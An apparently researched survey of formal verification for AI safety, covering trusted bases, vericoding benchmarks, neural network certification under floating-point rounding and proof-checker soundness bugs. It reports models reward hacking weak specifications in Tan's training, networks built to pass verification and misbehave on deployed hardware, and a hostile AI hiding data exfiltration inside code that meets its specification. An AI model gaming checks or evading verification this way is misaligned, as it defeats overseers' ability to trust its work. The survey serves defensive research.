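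Much of the guarantee depends on trusting the runtime. McCann's theorems describe a model in Rocq, but customers' workflows run on separate software. McCann compared the two by giving them the same random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug in how the runtime handled permissions. After the repair, more than 70,000 inputs produced no disagreement. This is good evidence that the runtime matches the model, but it comes from testing rather than proof, and a mismatch would make the theorems irrelevant to the workflows customers run.

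Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action, so that its recipient needn't trust the agent or repeat its calculations. A compiler first turns the policy into polynomials that equal zero when a condition is true and are positive when it is false. The condition *t* = *u* becomes (*t* − *u*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. In the payment example, let *n* be the new total and let *k* be 1 if the supplier is approved. The requirement that *n* = *s* + *a* and *k* = 1 becomes

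(*n* − *s* − *a*)² + (*k* − 1)² = 0

The sum is zero only if both squares are zero. The certificate shows the recipient, with a small chance of error, that the agent has values that satisfy the equation. Checking it is quick, but the trusted base grows to include the compiler, the choice of cryptographic parameters and the cryptographic assumptions, which somebody may one day refute. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate can't show that the policy was wise.

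### Verified code in place of a network

Containment restricts what a running AI can do, whereas Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. An AI would learn a task and then write what it had learned as ordinary code, with the kind of proof that he and Omohundro had proposed. People would run the code and leave the network switched off. As an analogy, he says that if Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio at the controls.

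The plan depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into programs. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, because people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs and cats can't turn any. He is extending a comparison of cats and people to AI by analogy, and no measurements support it yet.

AI's ability to write verified code is easier to measure. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. "Vericoding" is Tegmark's term for this. The models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages after each attempt.

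| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model | What accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | A verifier with an automatic solver |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 31% | A verifier with an automatic solver |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | A proof assistant's kernel |

Tegmark quotes the figures in the first column of results, and again relies on a 300-line proof checker. But a short checker can only check a complete proof. Lean produces one, while Dafny normally passes its verification conditions to a solver and reports the answer. In 2025, AI did best in Dafny, where users must normally trust the solver. The comparison between languages is imperfect because the sets of tasks differed and the models had seen far more mathematics than program verification in Lean.

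Results in Lean have improved greatly since. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a rerun of 423 of the Lean tasks. In the original set-up, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than GPT-5 had in 2025. It solved 60.3% once it could reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search a library of known results. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that settled all 189 tasks in Verina, one of the benchmarks in that set. This version of the task was easier in one respect, because the programs were already written. It also counted a proof that a program violates its specification as a success.

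Existing tests had become too easy, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one from programming competition problems. An AI wrote solutions in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The translation keeps the limits of machine arithmetic, so an addition that exceeds the largest number fails explicitly. A proof that the program always returns an answer must show that no such failure occurs. Requiring such a proof would therefore have exposed the overflow in the payment program. Given half an hour per statement, the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 and left almost all the others undecided.

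Ganguly and colleagues say that an accepted proof depends on the fixed statement, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel, which is right for the Lean version of the program. Anyone who runs the Rust version must also trust the translation and the Rust compiler. The team tested the translation by running both versions on the same inputs, and kept only programs whose outputs all matched.

As proofs become easier to produce, errors in specifications matter more, and the benchmarks contain many. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems with handwritten reference specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's creators accepted every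 finding.

An AI under pressure to succeed will find such weaknesses. For an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models by rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

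People would presumably take more care over a safety-critical specification than over a benchmark. But it would be much longer than a description of a sorting program, and a hostile AI would deliberately look for gaps in it. The AI could write code that meets the specification but also does something else, such as sending data to a server. Either the specification has to forbid this, or the programming language has to make it impossible.

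Replacing the network with code doesn't always remove the world model either. A proof that a program sorts a list needs no world model, but a proof that a program steers a rocket to a space station needs the physics of rockets, so its trusted base resembles that of the provable contracts in the preceding section. A developer could instead verify only part of the behaviour, for example that a medical program never recommends more than the maximum dose, and rely on testing for the quality of its diagnoses.

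### Bounds on a neural network's output

For some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. People can still try to prove limited properties of a neural network deployed for such a task. The usual one is robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if the input changes by at most a given amount.

A common method is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. Take a tiny network that tells a car to brake if *y* > 0. It has two sensor readings as inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

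*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5

Suppose that, allowing for sensor error, *x*₁ lies between 2 and 4 and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 2 and 5, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 1 and 4. All these values are positive, so *h*₁ also lies between 2 and 5, and *h*₂ between 1 and 4. The lowest value of *y* that these ranges allow is 2 × 2 − 4 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the verifier can't confirm that the car will brake.

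In fact, it always will. *h*₁ can be 2 only if *x*₁ is 2, and *h*₂ can be 4 only if *x*₁ is 4, but the separate ranges don't reflect that both depend on the same reading. One remedy is to split the range of *x*₁. If *x*₁ lies between 2 and 3, *y* is at least 2 × 2 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. If *x*₁ lies between 3 and 4, *y* is at least 2 × 3 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5. Together, the two cases prove that the car brakes. In large networks, the number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers often have to give up or accept looser bounds, which makes them less useful but not unsafe.

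### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

The calculation above used exact numbers. A deployed network almost always uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of 1. If the last layer of the braking network added 2²⁴ to its result and then subtracted it, the result would be unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic a result of 1 would become 0 and the car wouldn't brake.

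Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to efficiently find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Many verifiers now round their own calculations cautiously. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this solves a different problem, because the resulting bounds still describe how the network would behave in exact arithmetic.

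The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that use these differences to detect the precision or order of operations of the system they run on, and then change their classifications. Such a network can pass verification and misbehave once deployed, and every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

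Defenders of exact-arithmetic proofs might reply that ordinary networks contain no such traps and that rounding errors are tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how far this is true. The test used an existing certifier that calculates without rounding and whose code has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier relies on a number *L* that limits how fast the network's preference for one answer over another can change. If *m* is the lead of the chosen answer over a rival, and the input may move by at most ε, the answer is safe when

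*m* > *L*ε

With *L* = 2 and ε = 0.3, for instance, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so a lead of 0.7 is enough.

For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only when ε was around a millionth or less. No search at the standard sizes of ε refuted a certificate for an ordinary test image. Murray then altered the classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to certain internal values and cancelling it later. This amplified the rounding errors about a millionfold, but accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those it approved. In an altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

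Rounding is a minor worry if nobody is trying to exploit it. That assumption is often unjustified in AI safety agendas, because a hostile AI may have chosen the network's weights.

Murray's remedy is to include the rounding in the theorem. The new check roughly requires

*m* > *L*ε + *D*

where *D* bounds the effect of rounding on the input and on every other input within ε of it. If *D* were 0.2 in the example above, a lead of 0.7 would no longer be enough. On most of the networks Murray tested, the stricter check cost few certificates. Textbook bounds on rounding error hold for any order of additions, so this approach should also cope with parallel hardware, provided that each operation follows the floating-point standard. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another way out, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

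The stricter theorem removes one large assumption, but it doesn't leave a small trusted base. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms, and then ran the experiments with a separate, unverified Python program. He used generative AI to help write both. This is a modest risk for the theory, since Rocq checks each step and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main statements. An error in the Python program could still produce a false certificate. The older certifier, by contrast, had verified code but an inaccurate description of the network.

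Even a sound certificate establishes only that images within ε of a certified image receive the same label, and that label may be wrong. An image of a pedestrian in an unusual costume may also be much further than ε from any image the developers certified. The set of certified inputs takes the place of a world model, and somebody has to judge whether it covers the conditions on the road.

### Compact proofs of a network's performance

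A robustness certificate applies to one input and its neighbours. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. The proofs draw on interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its answers.

The test case is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has learned to pick the largest of several numbers. One could prove its accuracy by running it on every input, which for 64 possible numbers and four positions means 64⁴, or 16,777,216, sequences. Each additional position multiplies the work by 64, so this approach is infeasible for real language models.

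An explanation of the network can shorten the proof. If researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to its output, they can bound how strongly any smaller number could interfere. A proof that considers the numbers in pairs has only 64², or 4,096, main cases, plus a worst-case allowance for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but the bounds lost less accuracy when the explanation described the network more faithfully.

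Nobody has to trust the researchers' explanation of the network. If they have misunderstood the network, the allowance for what they left out becomes large and the bound becomes weak, but the bound is still true. The explanation is therefore outside the trusted base, like the search tools around a proof assistant's kernel. The base does include the program that calculates the bound, its arithmetic, and the argument that its method is valid. If that argument exists only on paper, the base also includes the people who check it.

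So far the method has worked only on very small networks. One obstacle is noise, meaning small effects that the explanation doesn't cover. Each needs its own worst-case allowance, and the allowances add up. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks that had learned another mathematical task, combining elements of a group. With their explanation, the researchers proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about 30% of the time that trying every input would take. Earlier explanations of the same networks had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound. This suggests that compact proofs are already a good test of explanations, whatever their prospects as safety guarantees.

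Average accuracy is also a weak guarantee against an adversary. In the example with four numbers, a network proven to be 99.9% accurate could still be wrong on 16,777 sequences, which is more than enough for a hidden trigger. The accuracy figure depends on how often each input occurs in use, and an attacker can choose the inputs on which the network fails.

The table below follows the pattern of the one for guarantees about the outside world.

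| Agenda | Software | Chips and sensors | World model | Specification | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Dafny's verifier and compiler; code that types the AI's output; Python runtime and operating system | Computers | Every effect passes through the interface | Boundary policy; match between model events and real ones | Reviewers of AI-written specifications; operators who approve folders and tools |
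| Governed workflows (McCann) | Rocq's kernel; a runtime that tests, not proofs, tie to the model | Computers | No hidden effects | Permission rules; definitions in the libraries | Those who grant permissions |
| Cryptographic certificates (Gabbay) | Compiler from logic to polynomials; certificate checker | Computers | Accurate data about the action | Policy; cryptographic assumptions | Policy authors; those who approve keys and parameters |
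| Verified code in place of a network | Kernel, or verifier and solver; any translator; compiler | Computers; sensors if the code controls a device | None for pure calculation; physics for tasks such as steering | Required behaviour and forbidden side effects | Specification authors |
| Network verification in exact arithmetic | Verifier; software that runs the network | Processors whose rounding doesn't change the answer | Certified inputs represent real conditions | Same answer within distance ε | Those who choose the inputs and ε |
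| Network verification with rounding (Murray) | Rocq's kernel; unverified Python certifier; software that runs the network | Processors that follow the floating-point standard | Certified inputs represent real conditions | Same answer within distance ε; axioms about matrices | Those who choose the inputs and ε; the auditor of the definitions |
| Compact proofs | Program that calculates the bound | Computers and their arithmetic | Inputs occur as often as assumed | Measure of accuracy and required level | Readers of any argument on paper |

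## How is the size of a trusted base measured?

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line proof checker, the shortest that any of these agendas relies on. It is written in Python and checks proofs in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. They say it runs in linear time and can check any proof in standard set theory, which can encode nearly all of mathematics. In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark said the program was 350 lines long and very easy to understand. The documentation for Cat's Eye Technologies' *Eqthy*, another small proof language, lists a Metamath checker named mmverify.py at about 360 lines.

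*raph leviens mmverify metamath python proof checker* (Levien, 2019) is a program that a Python programmer could probably read in full in an afternoon. It goes through a proof as a list of labels, each standing for a hypothesis, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and keeps a stack of statements. It adds each hypothesis to the stack. For each axiom or theorem, it takes the statements that the rule needs off the stack, works out what to substitute for the rule's variables, checks that everything matches symbol by symbol, and adds the conclusion. The proof is valid if the stack ends up holding only the theorem.

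### From 300 lines to millions

The checker imports four modules from Python's standard library and needs the Python interpreter to run. Counting the interpreter's hundreds of thousands of lines of C makes the trusted base about a thousand times larger. The interpreter in turn depends on a compiler and an operating system, and counting the operating system makes the total much larger again. In an exchange with Makarius and Nipkow (2016) on a mailing list for Isabelle users, Randy Pollack put the prover, compiler and operating system together at "millions of lines of code".

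Whether to count the platform under the checker, including its compiler, depends on who supplies the proofs. Pollack argued in 1996 that a bug in the platform is unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof. Appel, Michael and colleagues replied in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) that this is too optimistic when an adversary supplies the proofs, because the adversary can study the checker and its compiler and then design a proof that triggers a bug. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the supplier may be a hostile AI, so it seems right to count the platform.

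The 300 lines include a parser, which is short because Metamath files consist of symbols separated by spaces, but they don't include the axioms. The checker accepts every axiom in the file, so anyone who can insert a false one can prove anything. Metamath also introduces definitions as axioms, so someone has to check that they are harmless. Carneiro (2019) noted in *Metamath Zero* that much of the justification for Metamath's soundness takes place outside the verifier's kernel, and was designing a new language partly to fix this.

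The theorem statement is missing from the count too. According to the Metamath website, verifiers "just verify that the proof as stated is correct". To express *s* ≤ *L* for the payment program, the statement would first have to define the programming language, its numbers and the program in terms of sets. Those definitions all belong to the trusted base and could easily be longer than the checker.

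Even the length of a kernel can be uncertain. In a forum discussion, van Doorn (2025) estimated that the kernel of the proof assistant Lean has about 20,000 lines of code, but warned that nobody has defined exactly which code belongs to it. Separate programs that check the same proofs have 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code that only formats output.

### A count that includes the theorem

Appel and his colleagues wanted to find out how small a useful checker could be when the theorem was included in the count. Their application was proof-carrying code for the Sparc, a processor of the time. The theorem states that a given program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. They measured size in lines, excluding blank lines and comments.

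| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Checking proofs and comparing terms | 167 |
| Parser | 428 |
| Rest of the checker, in C | 208 |
| Axioms and definitions for logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

The code that does the checking makes up 6% of the trusted base, and the description of the processor makes up more than half. Measuring only the checker would have left out most of what users had to trust.

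The team repeatedly accepted longer code in one place to save reading elsewhere. For example, storing the axioms and definitions as a graph would have eliminated the checker's parser and saved 428 lines of C, but it would have replaced 1,865 lines of readable definitions with 22,270 entries that nobody could check by eye. The team also added 55 lines for arithmetic to avoid listing millions of facts such as 10 + 2 = 12 as axioms.

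The checker uses no libraries, makes only two kinds of request to the operating system, and compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions. To avoid having to trust the compiler, a person could compare these instructions with the C code one by one. This would be tedious but possible, whereas nobody could realistically do the same for a Python interpreter.

Several systems that run Java programs have been measured at 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines, and SpecialJ, a system based on proof-carrying code, at 36,000. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) puts the trusted code in SpecialJ's checker at about 26,000 lines. The 36,000 figure seems to include the software needed to run Java, which may explain the difference.

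Wu and his co-authors list what the 26,000 lines contain. About 23,000 belong to a program that turns machine code into a formula to be proved, and 700 to the rules of the type system, which the checker takes as axioms. The typing rules are the shortest of the four components, yet other researchers had found an unsound one in SpecialJ. In the smaller system, the typing rules are theorems with machine-checked proofs, so an unsound rule would fail the check.

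With the smaller base, a safety proof could be about 1,000 times as long as the program it described. SpecialJ's proofs were about an eighth as long as the program, not counting some type information that it sent separately. Wu and colleagues solved this problem by adding 366 trusted lines, most of them for a simple interpreter that reconstructs the proof from a short hint. Ranking by size alone would favour the smaller original version, which they considered impractical for real applications.

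### What the units miss

These projects counted lines, but there are other candidates. The table gives the main ones.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | How much a reviewer has to read | Difficulty of each line; learned data; hardware and people |
| Lines of specification | How much text people have to compare with their intentions | Requirements that the authors forgot |
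| Number of axioms or tools | How many separate things a user has to accept | Size and quality of each |
| Hours of expert review | Cost of an audit | Errors that the reviewers overlook |

Appel and his co-authors call lines of code a "crude quantitative measure", but better than none. The measure is appealing partly because longer programs seem to have more bugs. They cite a finding that early web browsers with Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a base of 2,668 lines would contain about one, though a rate from browsers may not apply to a carefully written proof checker.

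Line counts are hard to compare across languages and purposes. The same paper mentions a rule of thumb that ML, the language of many proof checkers, is about twice as concise as C for this kind of program. Even within ML, the core of a checker for higher-order logic had about 530 lines in one project and 5,715 in another, whose author wanted more speed.

Counting lines works even less well for AI systems, because the code that runs a neural network can be a few hundred lines long while its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. A line count would therefore make Scientist AI's trusted risk estimator look tiny. Other trusted parts, such as a gauge, a chip factory or a clerk who approves suppliers, have no lines to count.

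Counting lines of specification rewards omissions, as counting stated assumptions does. The firm in the payment example would score better by not mentioning approved suppliers. Counting axioms is no more reliable, because in the logic that Appel and his co-authors used, one additional line can declare a proof of every formula, including false ones.

Hours of expert review come closest to what people usually mean by ease of audit. They can also measure things other than code, such as a model of a supply chain. But the figure depends on the reviewer's skill and familiarity with the subject, and a careless reviewer finishes sooner. Anyone reporting it would also have to measure how many errors reviewers find, for example by planting a few beforehand. Published comparisons of trusted bases rarely use hours, probably because they are expensive to measure.

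Counting tools has been more popular. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2021 survey of computer-aided cryptography, compare dozens of verification tools by accuracy, scope, trust and usability. For many of the tools they give a trusted computing base, as a list of names without sizes. These are some of the entries:

| Tool | Trusted computing base in the survey |
|---|---|
| CertiCrypt | Coq (now Rocq) |
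| CryptoVerif | The tool itself |
| EasyCrypt | The tool itself; a solver |
| Dafny | Boogie; the solver Z3 |
| F* | Its type checker; the solver Z3 |
| Fiat Crypto | Coq; a C compiler |

CertiCrypt and CryptoVerif have the same number of entries in their trusted bases, but CertiCrypt relies on a general-purpose proof assistant with a small kernel and many other users, while CryptoVerif relies on its own specialised code. The lists also follow different conventions. F* and Fiat Crypto can both produce C programs that need compiling, but only Fiat Crypto's list includes a C compiler. The survey counts Boogie and Z3 separately for Dafny, whereas Moon and Varshney, in their work on containment, treat Dafny's verifier as one item.

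Barbosa and colleagues recommend that authors state clearly what they trust, and note that some papers are vague about it. They approve of crude metrics for comparing work by the same developers with the same tool, but warn that metrics such as lines of proof are often incomparable across tools and can mislead. Although the warning is about verification effort, it seems to apply at least as strongly to the trusted bases of AI safety agendas, which differ in what they prove as well as in their tools.

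### A recent count: Philipp's verification farm

AI agents can now produce verified software faster than people can read it, so it is more important to know what remains trusted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a "farm" in which agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. People decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which the agents were then not supposed to change, but they did not review the code or the proofs.

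The checkers read certificates. Suppose a solver reports that no choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

Its certificate could have two steps. Step 5 is the claim that *x* is true, with citations to conditions 1 and 2. The checker tests this claim by assuming that *x* is false. Condition 1 then requires *y* to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, which is impossible. Step 6 is a contradiction, with citations to step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it only follows the citations in the order given and never has to search for them.

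For most types of certificate, the farm has two checkers. Agents first write a specification in Isabelle, prove that a checker satisfying it accepts only valid certificates, and have Isabelle generate the checker's code. Other agents then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, against a specification that copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. The two checkers depend on different compilers and have separate proofs. If a user runs both, a false certificate gets through only if both checkers accept it.

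Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the statements that the first and second checkers accept only valid certificates, and let *c* be the statement that everything else behaves as assumed, including the specification they share. The guarantee is then

*c* ∧ (*k*₁ ∨ *k*₂) → *P*

As with the monitor in Safeguarded AI, the benefit of the extra component depends on its independence, and Philipp gives reasons for caution. Almost all the agents used the same model. The agents that wrote the second checker had read the specification and proofs for the first. Nobody has proved that the copied specification matches the original. Certificates about fixed-width integers and floating-point numbers have only one checker.

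Every product of the farm comes with a trust manifest that lists what its users still have to trust, including the programs that read input and print results, the tools whose output nothing checks, and any command that tells a prover to accept a step without proof. Each entry needs a justification. A separate tool searches the code for commands that skip proof and reports an error if they differ from those in the manifest. This is better than relying on authors to remember their assumptions, though no tool can find an assumption by searching the code if it doesn't appear there.

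Philipp gives sizes for much of the trusted code. The total below comes from adding them up.

| Trusted text | Non-blank lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications in Verus | 2,538 |
| Parsers and control programs for the generated checkers | 5,649 |
| Unverified parser for a Rust checker | 1,659 |
| Input and output code for the Rust checkers | 1,150 |
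| Tools that enforce the farm's rules | 1,357 |
| **Total** | **14,899** |

At 100 lines an hour, one person could read all of this in about four working weeks, but people reviewed only the specifications and their copies, which make up about a third of the total. Parsers and control programs make up almost half, and the agents tested these instead. For one parser, the original tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors, and three of those 15 could have led to false results. The agents then added tests that catch all 18.

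The total leaves out several large components:

- Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the software that runs or compiles its programs
- the Rust compiler and standard library
- Verus's front end, which translates Rust programs into logic, and its library of proven facts
- a program that expands the rules of certain logic problems before the solver sees them
- the operating system, the hardware and the machine that builds the software

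The Rust compiler alone is many times longer than everything in the table. Philipp names these components or explicitly excludes attacks on them, but doesn't give their sizes. The 14,899 lines are therefore only the trusted code specific to the farm, which also depends on a much larger trusted base shared with other projects.

No single user needs all the code in the total. For the type of certificate in the example above, the generated checker has 350 lines, of which 26 are specification and 324 are its parser and control program. This happens to match Tegmark's figure for Metamath. The Rust checker has 710 lines. Someone who runs both checkers has a better guarantee than someone who runs only the generated one, but by this count trusts 1,060 lines, about three times as many.

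### Where the defects were

Philipp tested the farm by planting 61 defects, including false certificates and altered specifications. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. Fourteen defects got through six gaps in the tools and procedures that enforce the farm's rules. Three of the gaps were incomplete safeguards, and three were missing ones. After repairs, the farm stopped all the planted defects, but the repairs targeted those same defects, so this is weak evidence that it would stop new ones.

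The enforcement tools make up only 9% of the lines in the table, but they are ordinary unverified code, and the agents had tested them less aggressively than the checkers. Length was also a poor guide to how much review a specification needed. The 986-line specification for one translation step went through six independent reviews, and four of them found flaws, even though the agents' own tests had all passed each time.

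Comparing the farm's checkers with existing ones revealed soundness bugs in three small and widely used programs that check solver certificates. (The kernels of Lean and Rocq, which are larger, have had soundness bugs too.)

- **lrat-check** accepts a final contradiction that cites no reasons, as if step 6 in the example had cited nothing. It therefore accepts a "proof" that *x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ and ¬*x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ can't both hold, although both hold whenever *x*₂ is true. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix.
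- **lrat-trim**, in version 0.2.0, accepts a step that treats a condition such as *x* ∨ ¬*x* as if it forced *x* to have a particular value. In fact the condition is always true and forces nothing. The development version already rejects such proofs.
- **drat-trim** reads numbers that start with a zero in base eight, so it takes 010 to mean 8. Given the conditions that *x*₈ is true and *x*₁₀ is false, with the second written as −010, it concludes that *x*₈ must be both true and false.

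The farm's verified checkers reject all three kinds of false proof. The last bug is in the code that reads the input, and a count of only a checker's logical core would leave out that code.

A checker can also accept a valid certificate for the wrong problem. Sundance, a solver for verifying programs, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. Given *x* = 1, a command to withdraw it, and then *x* = 2, it reported a contradiction and produced a certificate. The farm's verified checker correctly accepted the certificate because *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 do contradict each other. To detect the mistake, a checker has to read the original input itself, which makes its parser longer but removes the solver's handling of that input from the trusted base.

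Verus had the same kind of weakness. Philipp knew of three soundness bugs in the version that the farm used, all in the front end, which the 14,899 lines don't include. Each could make Verus accept a false statement about a program by sending the solver the wrong question, and the farm would then certify the solver's correct answer to that question. According to Philipp, the farm's own guarantee still holds, because its checkers avoid the program features that trigger the bugs and every certificate also has to pass a checker that doesn't depend on Verus.

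## Do smaller proof checkers fail less often?

The yardstick should work best for proof checkers. They all do the same job, so comparing them doesn't require comparing different specifications or world models, and most of a checker can be measured in lines of code. Failure also has a clear meaning, because every proof assistant has a statement, False, that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so someone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of it can prove anything, including that a program that empties the firm's account stays within its daily limit.

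### Two kinds of kernel

The older design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues announced in 1975. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, explains the idea in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). LCF has a data type for theorems, and its programming language, ML, lets only the kernel create values of that type. The kernel is a set of functions, one for each rule of inference. One of them takes the theorem *A* → *B* and the theorem *A* and returns the theorem *B*, or stops with an error if the two don't fit together. Code outside the kernel can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. Since every theorem in memory must have come from the rules, the system can throw away the steps that led to it. This was an advantage in the 1970s, when long proofs tended to fill the computer's memory.

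HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, close to the length of the Metamath checker that Tegmark cites, while Isabelle's has thousands.

Rocq and Lean use a richer logic, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. For instance, a proof of *A* → *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing the result with the statement, which can require calculation. Lists of 2 + 2 items and lists of 4 items have the same type, but the kernel must add 2 and 2 to confirm this. It therefore has to include an interpreter for a small programming language.

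These kernels also have built-in support for inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to construct their members. The natural numbers, for example, consist of 0 and the successor of each natural number. The kernel generates an induction rule, called a recursor, from each definition. In HOL Light and Isabelle, code outside the kernel derives the same rule from more basic principles. A mistake in that code normally produces an error message, but if a kernel generates a faulty recursor, it can accept a false theorem.

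All this takes more code. Van Doorn estimated that Lean's official kernel had about 20,000 lines, and Rocq's kernel also has tens of thousands. In return, users can save a proof as an object and give it to another program to check. One such program for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It has about 5,000 lines, depending on what one counts. According to the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of a Rust checker for Lean has over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

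### The record before 2026

Both designs have had soundness bugs. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a short proof of a contradiction in Isabelle. It uses a type *T* whose members are the truth values True and *c*, where *c* is defined as the statement that *T* has at least two different members. If *c* is true, True is the only member of *T*, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* contains both True and False, so *c* is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that ran through a type. The error was in the code that decides which definitions to admit, not in the rules of inference, and Isabelle's developers later fixed it.

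Rocq's record is worse. Its developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and in 2020 the team behind MetaRocq, a project to verify Rocq's kernel, put the average at one a year. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) attributes Rocq's bugs to complicated interactions among the kernel's many features. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel for this reason, and at first they seemed to have succeeded, since nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its history.

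Lean 4 rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which its developers extended, mostly to make it faster. Carneiro lists three additions:

- arithmetic on very large numbers
- nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees
- primitive projections, which extract one field from a record

Some soundness bugs in Lean 4 came from features that Lean 3 lacked. Comparing these two versions is more informative than comparing HOL Light with Rocq because they share a design and much of their code. The comparison suggests that new features are a source of bugs, although many more people and programs have looked for bugs in Lean 4 than in Lean 3.

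### A search with AI, and a false disproof

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (the checker that Carneiro's paper describes), and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda did worse than the official kernel, which is about four times as long, and this suggests that size isn't decisive. But the model had received more expert hints for some systems than for others, so the counts partly reflect where experts told it to look.

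The official kernel's clean result did not last, because Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject certain definitions that contained an undeclared variable. The Lean team fixed the bug on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, the bug was useful only to a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the team recommends for checking proofs from people or AIs who may be dishonest. Comparator exports the finished proof from a sandbox as plain data, so the proof can be checked without running any of the author's code.

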